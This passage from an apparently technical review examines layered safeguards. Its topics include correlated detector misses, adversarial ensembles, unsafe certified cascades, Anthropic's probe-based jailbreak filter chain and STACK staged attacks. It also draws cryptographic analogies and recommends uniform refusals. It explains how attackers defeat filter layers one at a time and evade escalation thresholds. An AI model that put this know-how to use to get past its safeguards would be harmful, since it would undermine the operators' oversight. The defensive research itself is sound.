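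| 5 | 0.2% | 55% | 98% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 46% | 99.8% | 46% |

Five detectors are much better than one if their misses are independent, but much worse if their misses coincide. In the second case, the operator has raised every threshold to limit total false alarms, and the extra detectors catch no additional attacks.

This loss occurs only if the false alarms remain independent while the misses coincide. Five copies of one detector would miss the same attacks and flag the same harmless inputs. The operator could therefore leave each copy's false alarm rate at 1% and still catch 75% of attacks, wasting only the money spent on the extra copies.

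An attacker can create the harmful mismatch. Ordinary inputs may set off different detectors for unrelated reasons, such as the name of a chemical or strange punctuation. But an attacker who rewrites a request to look innocent may lower every detector's score on it. False alarms on ordinary traffic don't change, because the attacker doesn't control what other people send. An operator who measured only ordinary traffic would see five detectors that seldom flag the same input, and might take this as evidence of diversity. A deliberate attack would probably also reduce the 55% that each detector catches alone, so the results could be worse than the last column of the table shows.

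The size of the loss also depends on the any-alarm rule. If the system averaged the five scores instead, independent errors on harmless inputs would largely cancel out, so the operator could set a much lower threshold for the same 1% of false alarms. Even if all five detectors always agreed on an attack's score, the average would then catch about 97% of attacks. But with averaging, as described earlier, an attacker who pushes one score down far enough can outweigh the others.

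Extra detectors have drawbacks besides false alarms. Littlewood and Strigini list the cost of owning each additional detector and the computing time it takes. Keeping components different can also have drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, who catch errors in the requirements by talking to each other.

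### What a correlated layer still adds

People sometimes conclude from all this that layering doesn't work, which goes too far. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who measured correlations among safeguards for language models, point out that correlation reduces the gain from a second layer without removing it. If the first layer misses a share p₁ of attacks, adding a second reduces the miss rate by

p₁ · (1 − Pr[second misses | first misses]).

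A second layer lowers the miss rate whenever it catches anything that the first one misses. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5.5%. Independent misses would bring it down to 1%, but 5.5% may be good enough for a defender who did not expect 1%.

The gain from adding a layer also depends on which layer is already there, even though the correlation between the two is the same either way. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, program 20 failed whenever program 8 did. Under the rule that one working program is enough, adding program 20 to program 8 would have prevented no failures, while adding program 8 to program 20 would have cut failures from 936 to 323.

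This defence of layering depends on the first layer's threshold staying the same. If the operator has to raise it to offset the second layer's false alarms, adding layers can reduce the share of attacks caught. Suppose a single detector catches 75% of attacks, while five detectors used together must run at higher thresholds, where each catches only 55%. If the five detectors' misses coincide on some share of attacks and are independent on the rest, the five together catch more attacks than the single detector as long as that share is below about 54%. In this example, that share equals the correlation between any two detectors' misses, so the limit is a correlation of about 0.54.

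Correlated layers can be well worth having, but the correlation alone doesn't show whether a particular layer is. A more direct test is to collect attacks that get past the existing layers and count how many the new layer catches. The test should set every layer to the threshold it would have after the addition, and also count the attacks that the old layers used to catch but now miss.

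## Ensembles built to resist attack: differing members, votes and cascades

Designers can influence how much the members of an ensemble overlap by training them to fail on different inputs, choosing detectors so that at least one catches each known attack, or combining the members by a rule backed by a proof. Only some of the resulting gains survived attacks on the whole ensemble.

### Why differing gradients are not enough

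An attacker with full access changes an image along a classifier's gradient, so two classifiers whose gradients point the same way can both fall to the same change. An obvious remedy is to train them until their gradients differ. The usual measure is the cosine similarity

S = (g_F · g_G) / (‖g_F‖ ‖g_G‖),

where g_F and g_G are the gradients of the losses of classifiers F and G. A loss is a number that is high when a classifier gives a low score to a particular label. S is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

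*TRS* (2021), named after its training method, "Transferability Reduced Smooth", shows that low similarity between classifiers' gradients does not by itself prevent attacks from transferring. A gradient describes a classifier at only one image, and it may be quite different a short distance away. For example, two decision boundaries could be shaped like staircases side by side, one shifted by half a step. Where one is level, the other is vertical, so their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. But the boundaries are never far apart, so a change that crosses one needs to be only a little larger to cross the other.

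The missing condition is smoothness. A classifier is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance between any two images:

‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ ≤ β ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

A staircase has a very large β, because the gradient swings round at every corner.

Suppose an attacker may change an image by an L2 distance of at most ε and wants both classifiers to give it the same wrong label. *TRS* proves that the chance of success, on images both classifiers originally get right, is at most

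(ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²),

provided that the denominator is positive. Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the classifiers' average losses on clean images, and B is the largest size their gradients can reach. S is the highest similarity over all images and labels. The remaining term, ℓ, is the smallest loss that either classifier has for the wrong label on any clean image, so it is large if both start out sure that the label is wrong.

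An attacker who wants to hurt both classifiers equally does best by moving in the direction halfway between their gradients, and √((1 + S)/2) is the fraction of that move that lies along each gradient. When the gradients are at right angles, this fraction is 0.71, the same as for the diagonal move against a randomized ensemble.

In an invented example, let ξ_F and ξ_G be 0.1 each, ℓ = 5, B = 3 and ε = 0.5.

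| Gradients | β | Both classifiers fooled, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction (S = 1) | 2 | 13% |
| Right angles (S = 0) | 2 | 10% |
| Right angles (S = 0) | 6 | 21% |
| Right angles (S = 0) | 10 | no limit |

Making the gradients orthogonal lowers the limit a little, but making the classifiers less smooth raises it by much more. At β = 10 the denominator is negative, so the theorem no longer gives a limit.

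The proof works because no change can point fully along two different gradients. It doesn't depend on how the attacker found the change, so the limit, unlike a measured transfer rate, covers joint attacks as well as images tuned on one classifier. But S and β are worst cases over every possible image, so they are hard to establish for a real network.

*Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (Wu, Chow and colleagues, 2023) reaches a related result for averages. It defines an ensemble's vulnerability as the largest change in its average loss that a small change to the input can cause. For N independent members, this falls in proportion to 1/√N, so four members halve it and a hundred cut it to a tenth. The derivation assumes each member's loss is linear near the image, which is reasonable only if the gradient stays roughly constant over the distance the attacker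 can move, and the staircases break this assumption too.

### Training members to differ

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced ADP, the older training method that Bui and colleagues used for their pair of classifiers. Members trained independently may end up making similar predictions. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), ADP counters this by rewarding diversity among the members' predictions during training. If that reduced the transfer of attacks between models, an attacker who tuned images on a substitute model would have little success against the ensemble.

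*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) included ADP among the published defences it attacked again. The tests in *TRS* indicate how badly ADP can fail. The table shows each ensemble's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. FGSM takes one step, while PGD takes 50 smaller ones. The attacks can change each pixel value by at most 0.01 or 0.02, which is about 2.5 or 5 units on the 255-unit brightness scale.

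| Ensemble | FGSM, limit 0.02 | PGD, limit 0.01 | PGD, limit 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Differing gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Differing gradients, smoothed at the image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

TRS ranks below ADP and below the ensemble with differing gradients alone when tested with FGSM, but the order reverses under fifty steps of PGD. The researchers also found that ADP's accuracy was much lower when they ran the attack for many steps, so an evaluation that stops early overstates its robustness.

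TRS adds two penalties to ordinary training. The first is the absolute value of S, because minimising S itself would reward exactly opposite gradients, which would make the two classifiers contradict each other. The second encourages smoothness indirectly, since smoothness is difficult to control directly. For each training image, the method searches the surrounding region for the point where the gradients are largest and penalises their size there. The fourth row of the table shows the result of applying this penalty only at the training image itself, and therefore how much of the protection comes from the search.

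Differing gradients alone gave no protection against PGD, which is consistent with the staircase picture. The researchers report that both penalties matter and that smoothness contributes slightly more. Since smoothness also makes each member harder to fool on its own, the 50.5% is not due only to combining differing members. The comparison with other ensembles can't separate the two effects.

The TRS ensemble also did better against images tuned on substitute models. The researchers trained three ordinary ensembles as substitutes, used them to tune 18 altered versions of each image, and counted the attack as successful if any version fooled the target. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.06 on the alterations, TRS classified over 25% of images correctly, while the other ensembles tested got less than 6% right.

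These are gains over earlier methods, but from a low base. With changes limited to 0.02, which are still hard to see, five in six attacked images fooled the TRS ensemble. An attack called EAD, which has no fixed limit and instead trades off the size of the change against the attack's success, left the ensemble with 11.7% accuracy at one setting and 0.1% at a more aggressive one. The researchers improved the ensemble by also training its members on attacked images, the standard way to strengthen a single classifier.

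As in the tests of randomized ensembles, DVERGE's members resisted most attacks tuned on one another, but PGD still reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 10.5%.

### One effective detector for every attack

An operator who has to buy ready-made detectors can't train them together. Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, consider a defender who has a set of finished detectors and no data for training or tuning. The attacker can choose among several known attack methods, and the defender doesn't know which one the attacker will use. Their coverage condition is that at least one detector works well against each method.

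Requiring coverage is weaker than requiring every detector to be good, but it makes the detectors' outputs harder to merge. In a majority vote or an average, the other detectors can outweigh the one that recognises the attack, while the any-alarm rule accumulates false alarms from all of them.

Granese and colleagues look for a compromise that is never too far from any detector. Let q_k be the probability that detector k gives to the input being an attack. The merged probability q is the one that solves

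min over q, max over k, of D(q_k ‖ q),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly q stands in for q_k. The solution is a weighted average of the detectors' outputs, with the weights recomputed for each input.

With only two verdicts, the detector that q represents worst always has either the highest or the lowest output, so those two outputs alone determine the result. Suppose four detectors give 0.99, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. Their plain average is 0.29, but the merged probability is 0.51, because the one confident detector keeps its influence however many others disagree. The same property can help an attacker. If three detectors give 0.9 and the attacker pushes the fourth down to 0.0001, the plain average is 0.68, but the merged probability is 0.41.

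To test the rule, the researchers trained four very simple detectors, each on one variant of PGD, and compared the merged detector with NSS, the strongest earlier detector of this type. They altered each image in several ways at once and gave a detector credit only if it flagged every version. Each simple detector failed badly on some attacks. One caught no images from a particular PGD attack, but the merged detector's AUROC on that attack was 92.1%, against 76.1% for NSS. In the most extreme case on CIFAR-10, with 13 simultaneous attacks, the merged detector's AUROC was 79.5 percentage points higher than that of NSS. NSS did slightly better than the merged detector against attacks that made small changes to each pixel, which resembled the attacks in its training data.

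If no member is effective against an attack, merging can't repair that. A weighted average never exceeds the highest output, so an input that all four detectors consider harmless gets a low merged score under any choice of weights. Granese and colleagues give a limit for attacks that no detector was trained on:

error on the new attack ≤ error on the known attacks + d + c.

Here d measures how much the distribution of altered images differs between the new attack and the known ones, and c measures how much the correct verdicts differ between the two settings. If the new attack resembles a known one, d is small and the detectors also work on the new attack. But d can be as large as 2, and once it exceeds 1, the limit on the error rate is above 100% and no longer rules out any error rate.

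All these attacks targeted only the image classifier, not the detectors. The researchers leave attacks on the detectors to future work, and argue that having several detectors for the same attack would make such attacks impractical. The joint attacks by He and colleagues give little support to that argument. Covering a list of attacks protects against an adaptive attacker only if the list includes attacks tuned on the merged detector. All four detectors here also judge an image solely by the classifier's output scores, so an altered image that produced the scores of an ordinary picture with a different label could get past all of them at once.

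### Certificates that fail in a cascade

For some classifiers, a program can prove that no attack within a given limit works on a particular image. Such a proof is called a certificate. A classifier F is robust at an image x, for a limit ε, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A program that issues certificates is sound if it certifies only images that are safe, though it may fail to certify some safe ones. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies. It doesn't depend on how well anyone searches for attacks, so gradient masking can't inflate it.

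In 2018, Wong and others tried to raise certified accuracy with a cascade, which runs several classifiers in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer. If no answer is certified, it returns the last classifier's answer without a certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the cascade is not safe, even though each certificate is a proof.

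Their counterexample needs only two classifiers. For example, suppose the input is a single number and the limit is 1. Each classifier answers "dog" below its boundary and "cat" above it, with the first classifier's boundary at 3 and the second's at 0. Each certifies an input that is more than 1 away from its own boundary.

| Input | First classifier | Second classifier | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
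| 2.5 | dog, not certified | cat, certified | cat, certified |
| 1.9 | dog, certified | cat, certified | dog, certified |

The two inputs are only 0.6 apart, so the cascade's certificate for "cat" at 2.5 is false. Both classifiers' own certificates are still true, and neither classifier changes its answer between the two inputs. But the cascade uses the second classifier's answer at 2.5 and the first's at 1.9, and the second classifier's certificate covers only that classifier's answers.

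The first classifier already answered "dog" at 2.5, because its certificate at 1.9 guarantees the same answer everywhere within a distance of 1. So an earlier or later classifier can take over with a certified wrong answer only if it disagreed with the cascade on the original input. Mangal and colleagues use this in their attack, CasA. It lists the classifiers that disagree and, for each one, looks for a nearby image that this classifier certifies and every earlier one does not. It also always tries the last classifier, because the cascade uses its answer when no classifier has a certificate, and the attack then needs only a wrong label.

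They ran CasA on the cascades that Wong's group had published. The table gives four of the 15 settings, with the limit on how much each pixel value could change.

| Images and limit | Best single classifier, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
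| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.8% |

In the worst case, CasA fooled the cascade on almost 89% of the images that the cascade had labelled correctly and certified. In the setting shown in the first row, the operator would have gained less than one percentage point of claimed accuracy and lost most of the real protection.

Mangal and colleagues also write that a cascade under attack is almost always less accurate than the certified accuracy of its best member. In their own results, this held in 7 of the 15 settings, all on MNIST. In every CIFAR-10 setting, the cascade stayed above its best member's certified accuracy. Those cascade figures come from only one attack, though, and a better one may lower them. On MNIST with the limit of 0.3, they mostly ran the attack with a faster stand-in for the certificates to save computing time. When they used the real certificates, the cascade's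 accuracy fell from 7.7% to 4.9%.

### A vote that keeps the guarantee

One can avoid the problem by averaging the members' scores and certifying the result as if it were a single large network, but that usually requires access to every member's internals. Mangal and colleagues offer a rule that needs only the members' answers and certificates.

Each member votes for its label, possibly with more weight than others, and the label with the most votes wins. The ensemble certifies the winner w only if, for every other label k,

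V₁(w) > V₀ + V₁(k),

where V₁ counts votes from members that certified their answer and V₀ counts all votes from members that did not.

The proof is short. Members that certified their answer can't change it within the limit. The others might, and in the worst case they all switch to the strongest rival. If the inequality holds, the winner is still ahead even then. In the example at 2.5, the certified vote for "cat" and the uncertified vote for "dog" each have weight 1, so the ensemble withholds the certificate that the cascade wrongly gave.

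The argument makes no assumption about how the members' failures are correlated, because it allows for the strongest possible joint attack, in which the attacker changes every uncertified member's vote at once.

Safety places stricter demands on the members. Mangal and colleagues imagine three classifiers that each correctly certify 50 of 100 images. If the first certifies images 1 to 50, the second 26 to 75, and the third 1 to 25 and 51 to 75, then two of the three certify each of the first 75 images, so the vote certifies all 75. No other arrangement could certify more, because the three classifiers have 150 correct certificates in total and each image needs two.

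If all three classifiers covered the same 50 images, the vote would certify 50, no more than one classifier alone. If each covered a separate set of 33 images, the vote would certify none. Under the any-alarm rule, one detector's success is enough, but a vote needs two members to succeed on the same image. The members therefore have to fail on different images while still overlapping on those they get right.

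The weights can be learned from data instead of chosen by hand, but learning them brought no improvement in the researchers' experiments. With the members of Wong's cascades, an equal vote on MNIST certified as little as 0.01% of images, while the best member certified 95.5%. Wong's group had trained each later member on the images that earlier ones could not certify, so the sets of images that different members could certify hardly overlapped. In most cases, the learned weights gave one member more than 99% of the vote, which made the ensemble effectively a single classifier.

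The researchers then trained three members separately on all the data, but these were too similar. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255, an equal vote certified 43.5% of images, compared with 46.4% for the best member. No vote in their experiments certified more images than the best member did. The 75 out of 100 remains hypothetical until somebody finds a way to train members with the right overlap.

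### Escalation chains in use

An escalation chain gives up some of this protection to save compute. If its lightweight first stage flags 98% of a given set of attacks, the chain can't catch more than 98% of them, however good the second stage is. The designer can compensate by setting the first threshold very low, but then the second stage has to check more inputs.

In the two-stage system described earlier, a small classifier screens first and a larger one checks what it flags. Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal tests. That is sensible, but those attacks were not designed to stay under the threshold.

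They also describe the chain that followed it, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first stage is a probe of the language model's internal numbers, similar to the probes built for Gemini. In the paper's example with two open models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, or word fragment, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

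z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

The probe's score thus affects both whether the system escalates and whether it refuses, so wording that lowers the score helps the attacker at both stages. Suppose, with invented thresholds, that the system escalates when the probe's score is above −2 and refuses when z is above 0. If an attacker gets the probe's score down to −3, the exchange passes without reaching the classifier, even if the classifier would have scored it at 10. If the probe's score is −1, the exchange reaches the classifier, but the system refuses only if the classifier scores it above 1.22.

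The probe keeps scoring throughout the reply, so the attacker has to keep its score low from beginning to end. It uses a running average so that one odd word doesn't trigger an escalation. The probe also seems to complement the classifier well. On about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems, the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. All of them were trained on similar data, so the difference probably comes from their different inputs.

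With every system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, averaging the probe and the classifier let through clearly fewer attacks than either did alone. Averaging two classifiers helped only modestly. The fixed rate of false alarms makes this the fair comparison described in the previous section. But the researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for testing, although they report that equal weights did almost as well. The exchanges were also old attacks, so the low correlation between the probe and the classifier may not hold against an attacker who tunes a prompt on both.

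Anthropic tested the whole system by having participants in a paid programme try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The single classifier in the table reads the reply together with the prompt.

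| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 |
| Single classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 |

The small-then-large chain had nearly the same rate of vulnerabilities as the single classifier, about 0.009 per thousand attempts. But the chain's second stage came from a newer language model than the single classifier did, so a better second stage may have hidden a loss of security from the small first stage.

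With the probe, the rate fell to 0.005 per thousand attempts (one vulnerability in 198,000), the lowest of the four systems. One vulnerability is too few to rank the systems with confidence. At the rate of the small-then-large chain, the same number of attempts would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance of finding one or none would have been 12%. These figures treat attempts as independent, which is generous, since a person who finds a promising approach will keep trying variations. The questions and payments also changed between tests.

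The savings are much better established. During December 2025, Anthropic ran the probe-based system in the background on real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges, or about one in 110 of those escalated. The 2025 version of these filters had refused 0.38%.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has divided the work between stages differently, using a fast first stage that only determines whether a conversation is about biology and a slower one that judges whether it is harmful. A topic is easier to recognise than an attack, but an attacker can still try to disguise the topic. If the disguise works, the conversation never reaches the slower stage.

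No participant in the programme found a single method that got answers to all eight questions past either chain. A footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the programme did find such methods against the small-then-large chain, with substantial effort and automated tools. Paid participants had not found them in their 569,000 attempts.

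## What an attacker learns when a layer refuses

The effort needed to get past a layered defence depends partly on what the attacker learns from each failed attempt. An attacker who can see which layer refused can defeat the layers one at a time, so the total effort is the sum of the effort each layer takes. If the attacker sees only that the attempt was refused, they may have to defeat every layer in a single attempt, and the effort can multiply with each layer instead.

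### A lock that clicks

Suppose a combination lock has three dials with 1,000 settings each, and each dial clicks at the right setting. A thief can turn one dial until it clicks, then move to the next, and open the lock in at most 3,000 tries. If the dials are silent and the thief learns only whether the lock opens, it can take up to a billion tries (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). A fourth dial would add at most 1,000 tries for the clicking lock but multiply the maximum for the silent one by 1,000.

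WiFi Protected Setup, a feature of many home routers, let a device join a network by giving the router's eight-digit PIN. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), the router's reply to a wrong PIN revealed whether the first four digits were right, so an attacker could guess the two halves separately. The second half had only three unknown digits, because the last digit is a checksum that anyone can calculate from the other seven. An attacker therefore needed at most 10,000 tries for the first half and 1,000 for the second, or 11,000 in total, compared with 100 million for eight unknown digits. The checksum accounts for a factor of 10 in that reduction, and the router's replies account for the remaining factor of about 900.

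### What the comparison assumes

The figure of 3,000 applies only if the thief can find each setting separately, moving one dial does not disturb another, and the lock allows unlimited tries.

A thief may be able to find only some of a lock's settings separately. Suppose the lock has three dials with 1,000 settings each. If it clicks only when the first two dials are both right, the thief needs up to a million tries for that pair and up to 1,000 more for the last dial. If each dial clicks independently, the thief can turn all three at once and finish within 1,000 tries. An attacker can't test a chain of filters all at once like this, because a prompt that the first filter blocks never reaches the next one.

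If the right setting of each dial depends on the positions of the others, the thief loses the first click while searching for the second, and the work can grow towards a billion again. Weaker interference adds less work. If 1 in 20 combinations of separately found solutions still works, the thief must try about 20, which makes the work about 20 times greater. Text filters can interfere in this way because wording that gets a request past one filter may make another flag it, or may distract the model from giving a useful answer.

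A limit on tries protects both locks, but it protects the silent one much more. With 100 tries, the thief opens the clicking lock about 1 time in 6,000 and the silent one 1 time in 10 million. A thief who gets 100 tries at each of a million locks would expect to open more than 160 if they all click, but probably none if they are all silent.

### Encrypting a message twice

Cryptographers have answered the same question exactly for some combinations. A cipher uses a secret key to turn a message into text that is unreadable without the key. DES, once the US federal standard, has 56-bit keys, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Encrypting a message twice with separate keys gives 2¹¹² possible pairs, and it seems that an attacker can't test either key without also guessing the other.

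A meet-in-the-middle attack avoids trying every pair. The attacker needs a message x and its double encryption y. If E encrypts, D decrypts, and the keys are k₁ and k₂, then

y = E(k₂, E(k₁, x)), and therefore E(k₁, x) = D(k₂, y).

The attacker encrypts x with every key and stores the results, then decrypts y with every key and looks for a match among the stored results. This takes 2⁵⁶ + 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ operations, twice as many as trying every key of the single cipher. Because DES works on 64-bit blocks, about 2⁴⁸ wrong pairs of keys also match by chance, but a second known message eliminates nearly all of them.

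The double cipher never clicks. The attacker produces the click at home by running each half separately and comparing the results in the middle.

Merkle and Hellman (1981), in *On the security of multiple encryption*, applied a related attack to a proposal to encrypt three times with two keys. The attack took about 2⁵⁶ operations, but also needed 2⁵⁶ words of memory, or 576,000 terabytes at eight bytes a word. They concluded that the third step added little to double encryption, but that either method was significantly more secure than encrypting once.

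Aiello, Bellare and colleagues (1998) show in *Security Amplification by Composition* that double encryption also helps in a way that doesn't depend on memory. They treat the cipher as ideal, meaning each key scrambles messages at random, and count an attack as successful even if it only tells the cipher from random scrambling. After t cipher computations, the attacker's advantage, roughly the chance of success, is at most t/2⁵⁶ against a single cipher with 56-bit keys and t²/2¹¹² against the double one.

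| Cipher computations | Single cipher, at most | Double cipher, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁴⁵ | 1 in 2,048 | 1 in 4.2 million |
| 2⁵⁰ | 1 in 64 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 2⁵⁵ | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 2⁵⁶ | certain | certain |

When an attacker has a small budget, the chances of breaking each cipher multiply, which makes success less likely. This protection shrinks as the budget grows and disappears at 2⁵⁶. A second cipher can therefore add a lot of security against most attackers but almost none against the best-equipped one.

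Longer chains are harder to analyse. Even and Goldreich, in *On the Power of Cascade Ciphers*, show that l × 2ᵏ trials are enough to work out the behaviour of a chain of l ciphers with k-bit keys, the same sum as for the clicking dials. This total counts only runs of the individual ciphers and leaves out the work of searching through combinations of the results. Gazi and Maurer (2009), in *Cascade Encryption Revisited*, found that for ciphers like DES, longer chains improve security up to a limit.

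### Two fingerprints for one file

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value that serves as its fingerprint. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same value, which a forger could use to swap one document for another. Finding a collision by brute force takes about 2ⁿᐟ² tries for an n-bit value, or 2⁸⁰ for 160 bits.

Joux (2004), in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions*, showed that joining the outputs of two unrelated 160-bit hash functions, F and G, makes collisions little harder to find if at least one of the functions is iterated, as most are. An iterated function processes a message block by block and carries an intermediate value from each block to the next. Cryptographers had commonly believed that the work of finding a collision would multiply, to about 2¹⁶⁰, because the two messages must agree on both functions.

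If F is iterated, the attacker first finds two different opening blocks that lead F to the same intermediate value. From there, the attacker finds two interchangeable second blocks, and so on for 80 rounds. Each round takes about 2⁸⁰ operations. Choosing one block from each pair gives 2⁸⁰ different messages, all with the same F value, and two of them will probably also have the same G value. The total is about

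80 × 2⁸⁰ + 2⁸⁰ = 81 × 2⁸⁰,

or roughly 2⁸⁶. Adding G therefore makes the attack about 80 times as expensive, when the designers might have hoped for a factor of 2⁸⁰.

The attack still works if G is a perfectly random function unconnected to F, though it takes slightly more work. Each free choice between two blocks changes G's value but leaves F's the same, so the attacker can keep F solved while searching for a solution to G. When an attacker can do this, the independence of the two parts is not enough to make the work multiply.

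Any collision in the joined value is a collision in both functions, so the joined value is still at least as hard to attack as the stronger of the two. If somebody finds a quick way to produce collisions in F, G still protects the joined value. Joux also examined several published schemes that seemed vulnerable to his attack and was surprised to find that something in each one prevented it.

### What a chain of ciphers guarantees

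*Cascade Ciphers* (Maurer and Massey, 1993) shows with a small counterexample that a chain of ciphers doesn't have the same guarantee. The alphabet in the example is A, B, C and D, and each cipher has two equally likely keys.

| Cipher | A becomes | B becomes | C becomes | D becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, key 0 | C | D | A | B |
| First, key 1 | C | D | B | A |
| Second, key 0 | C | D | A | B |
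| Second, key 1 | D | C | A | B |

Suppose the sender only sends A or B, and the attacker knows this. The second cipher alone is perfectly secure, because it turns either letter into C or D with equal probability. But if the first cipher runs before it, A becomes C and then A again, while B becomes D and then B again. The chain sends every message unencrypted because the first cipher turns A and B into letters that the second doesn't protect.

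A chain of ciphers with independent keys is provably at least as hard to break as its first cipher. Even an attacker who has all the other keys, and can therefore convert between the chain's output and the first cipher's output, must still break the first cipher. The other keys don't help with this because they are unrelated to the first key, and the attacker could have generated similar ones. If the order of the ciphers doesn't affect the result, any of them can count as the first, so the chain is at least as hard to break as its strongest cipher.

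Layered ciphers need independent keys. Some ciphers add a secret stream of bits to the message, and applying such a cipher twice with the same key returns the original message.

### Where detectors differ from ciphers

An attacker looking for a cipher's key must find one among 2⁵⁶, and normally can't tell when a guess is nearly correct. Learned detectors have many weaknesses and tend to give similar inputs similar scores, so an attacker can improve an attack gradually. A detector's misses also come from its training data and design, which several layers may share, whereas a cipher's key is chosen at random. That is why cryptographers can calculate the minimum effort some attacks on an ideal cipher require, while tests on a detector show only the least effort needed by any attack found so far.

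The attacks on ciphers don't apply directly to detectors. The meet-in-the-middle attack runs the second cipher backwards, and an attacker generally can't run a language model and its filters backwards. The counterexample by Maurer and Massey has a counterpart, though, because a safeguard that rewrites a prompt may turn it into text that a later filter handles badly. This can't happen if every detector receives the same unaltered input.

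Testing a language model's safeguards without regard to their layers can be very misleading. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one test set of harmful requests, attacks that ignored the layers succeeded 0% of the time, a staged attack 71%, and a staged attack prepared without access to the target 33%. The 33% may be too high for a true outsider, because the researchers checked candidate attacks against individual components when choosing which to use. However, they also favoured the defence by setting the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most services could accept. They built the target system from openly available models, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial safeguards.

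### Making refusals look alike

McKenzie and colleagues recommend that a refusal look the same whether a filter or the model produced it. At the time, Anthropic's API for Claude Opus 4 reported which component had blocked a request, and outsiders could infer this for OpenAI's GPT-5.

How much a defender gains by hiding which layer refused depends on how strong the layers are. Suppose an attacker makes blind attempts against three layers, each of which misses a share p of attempts independently of the others, and solutions found separately can be combined without interfering with each other. Defeating the layers one at a time then takes 3/p attempts on average, while defeating all three at once takes 1/p³.

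| Each layer misses | Average attempts, layers separately | Average attempts, all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 8 |
| 10% | 30 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 1,000,000 |

Hiding which layer refused adds almost no security when the layers are weak, and little when they share the same weakness. If all three layers miss the same 1% of attempts, an attacker needs only about 100 attempts on average to get through, even if every refusal looks the same.

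Honest users also can't see the reason for a uniform refusal. A chemistry student can't tell whether to reword the question or ask for a less detailed answer, and a developer whose application stops working can't tell which filter to report. The operator can log the reason, but users then depend on the operator to look it up.

If a service displays a reply while the model is still writing it and a filter cuts the reply off halfway, the user can see that the prompt was accepted, even if every layer refuses in the same words. To hide this, the service would have to hold back every reply until the last check had finished, which would make all users wait longer.

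McKenzie and colleagues did not test whether uniform refusals stop an attack. The router PIN is better evidence that concealment matters, but that secret was literally a number with two separate halves.

### Making refusals take the same time

A refusal that arrives quickly probably came from an early layer. To hide this, McKenzie and colleagues suggest sending each request through every stage even after one has flagged it. In a pipeline where any stage can refuse a request, this adds little computation because only refused requests would otherwise skip stages. If a service refuses 0.1% of ordinary conversations, running the remaining stages on them adds at most about 0.1% to its normal computation, although a flood of attacks would add more.

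An escalation chain would need much more additional computing, because its second stage would have to check all the traffic. In the earlier example with a small and a large classifier, this would roughly triple the computing. The operator could instead delay all the fast replies to match the slow ones, which avoids the extra computing but makes every user wait. McKenzie and colleagues do not measure what equal timing achieves, and it would be of little use without uniform refusals.

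### Keeping components private

Uniform refusals and timing don't help if the attacker has a copy of the filters, because the attacker can then test each one individually, as in the attack on double encryption. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers not to publish their safeguards or closely related ones, and not to let outsiders query the filters separately. They also recommend making filters unlike public models, for example by training them on private data, so that an attack developed on a public model is less likely to work on the filters.

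The advice is plausible, but they did not compare private filters with public ones. In He and colleagues' experiments, attacks transferred unevenly between the three image detectors, which suggests that the benefit would vary a great deal.

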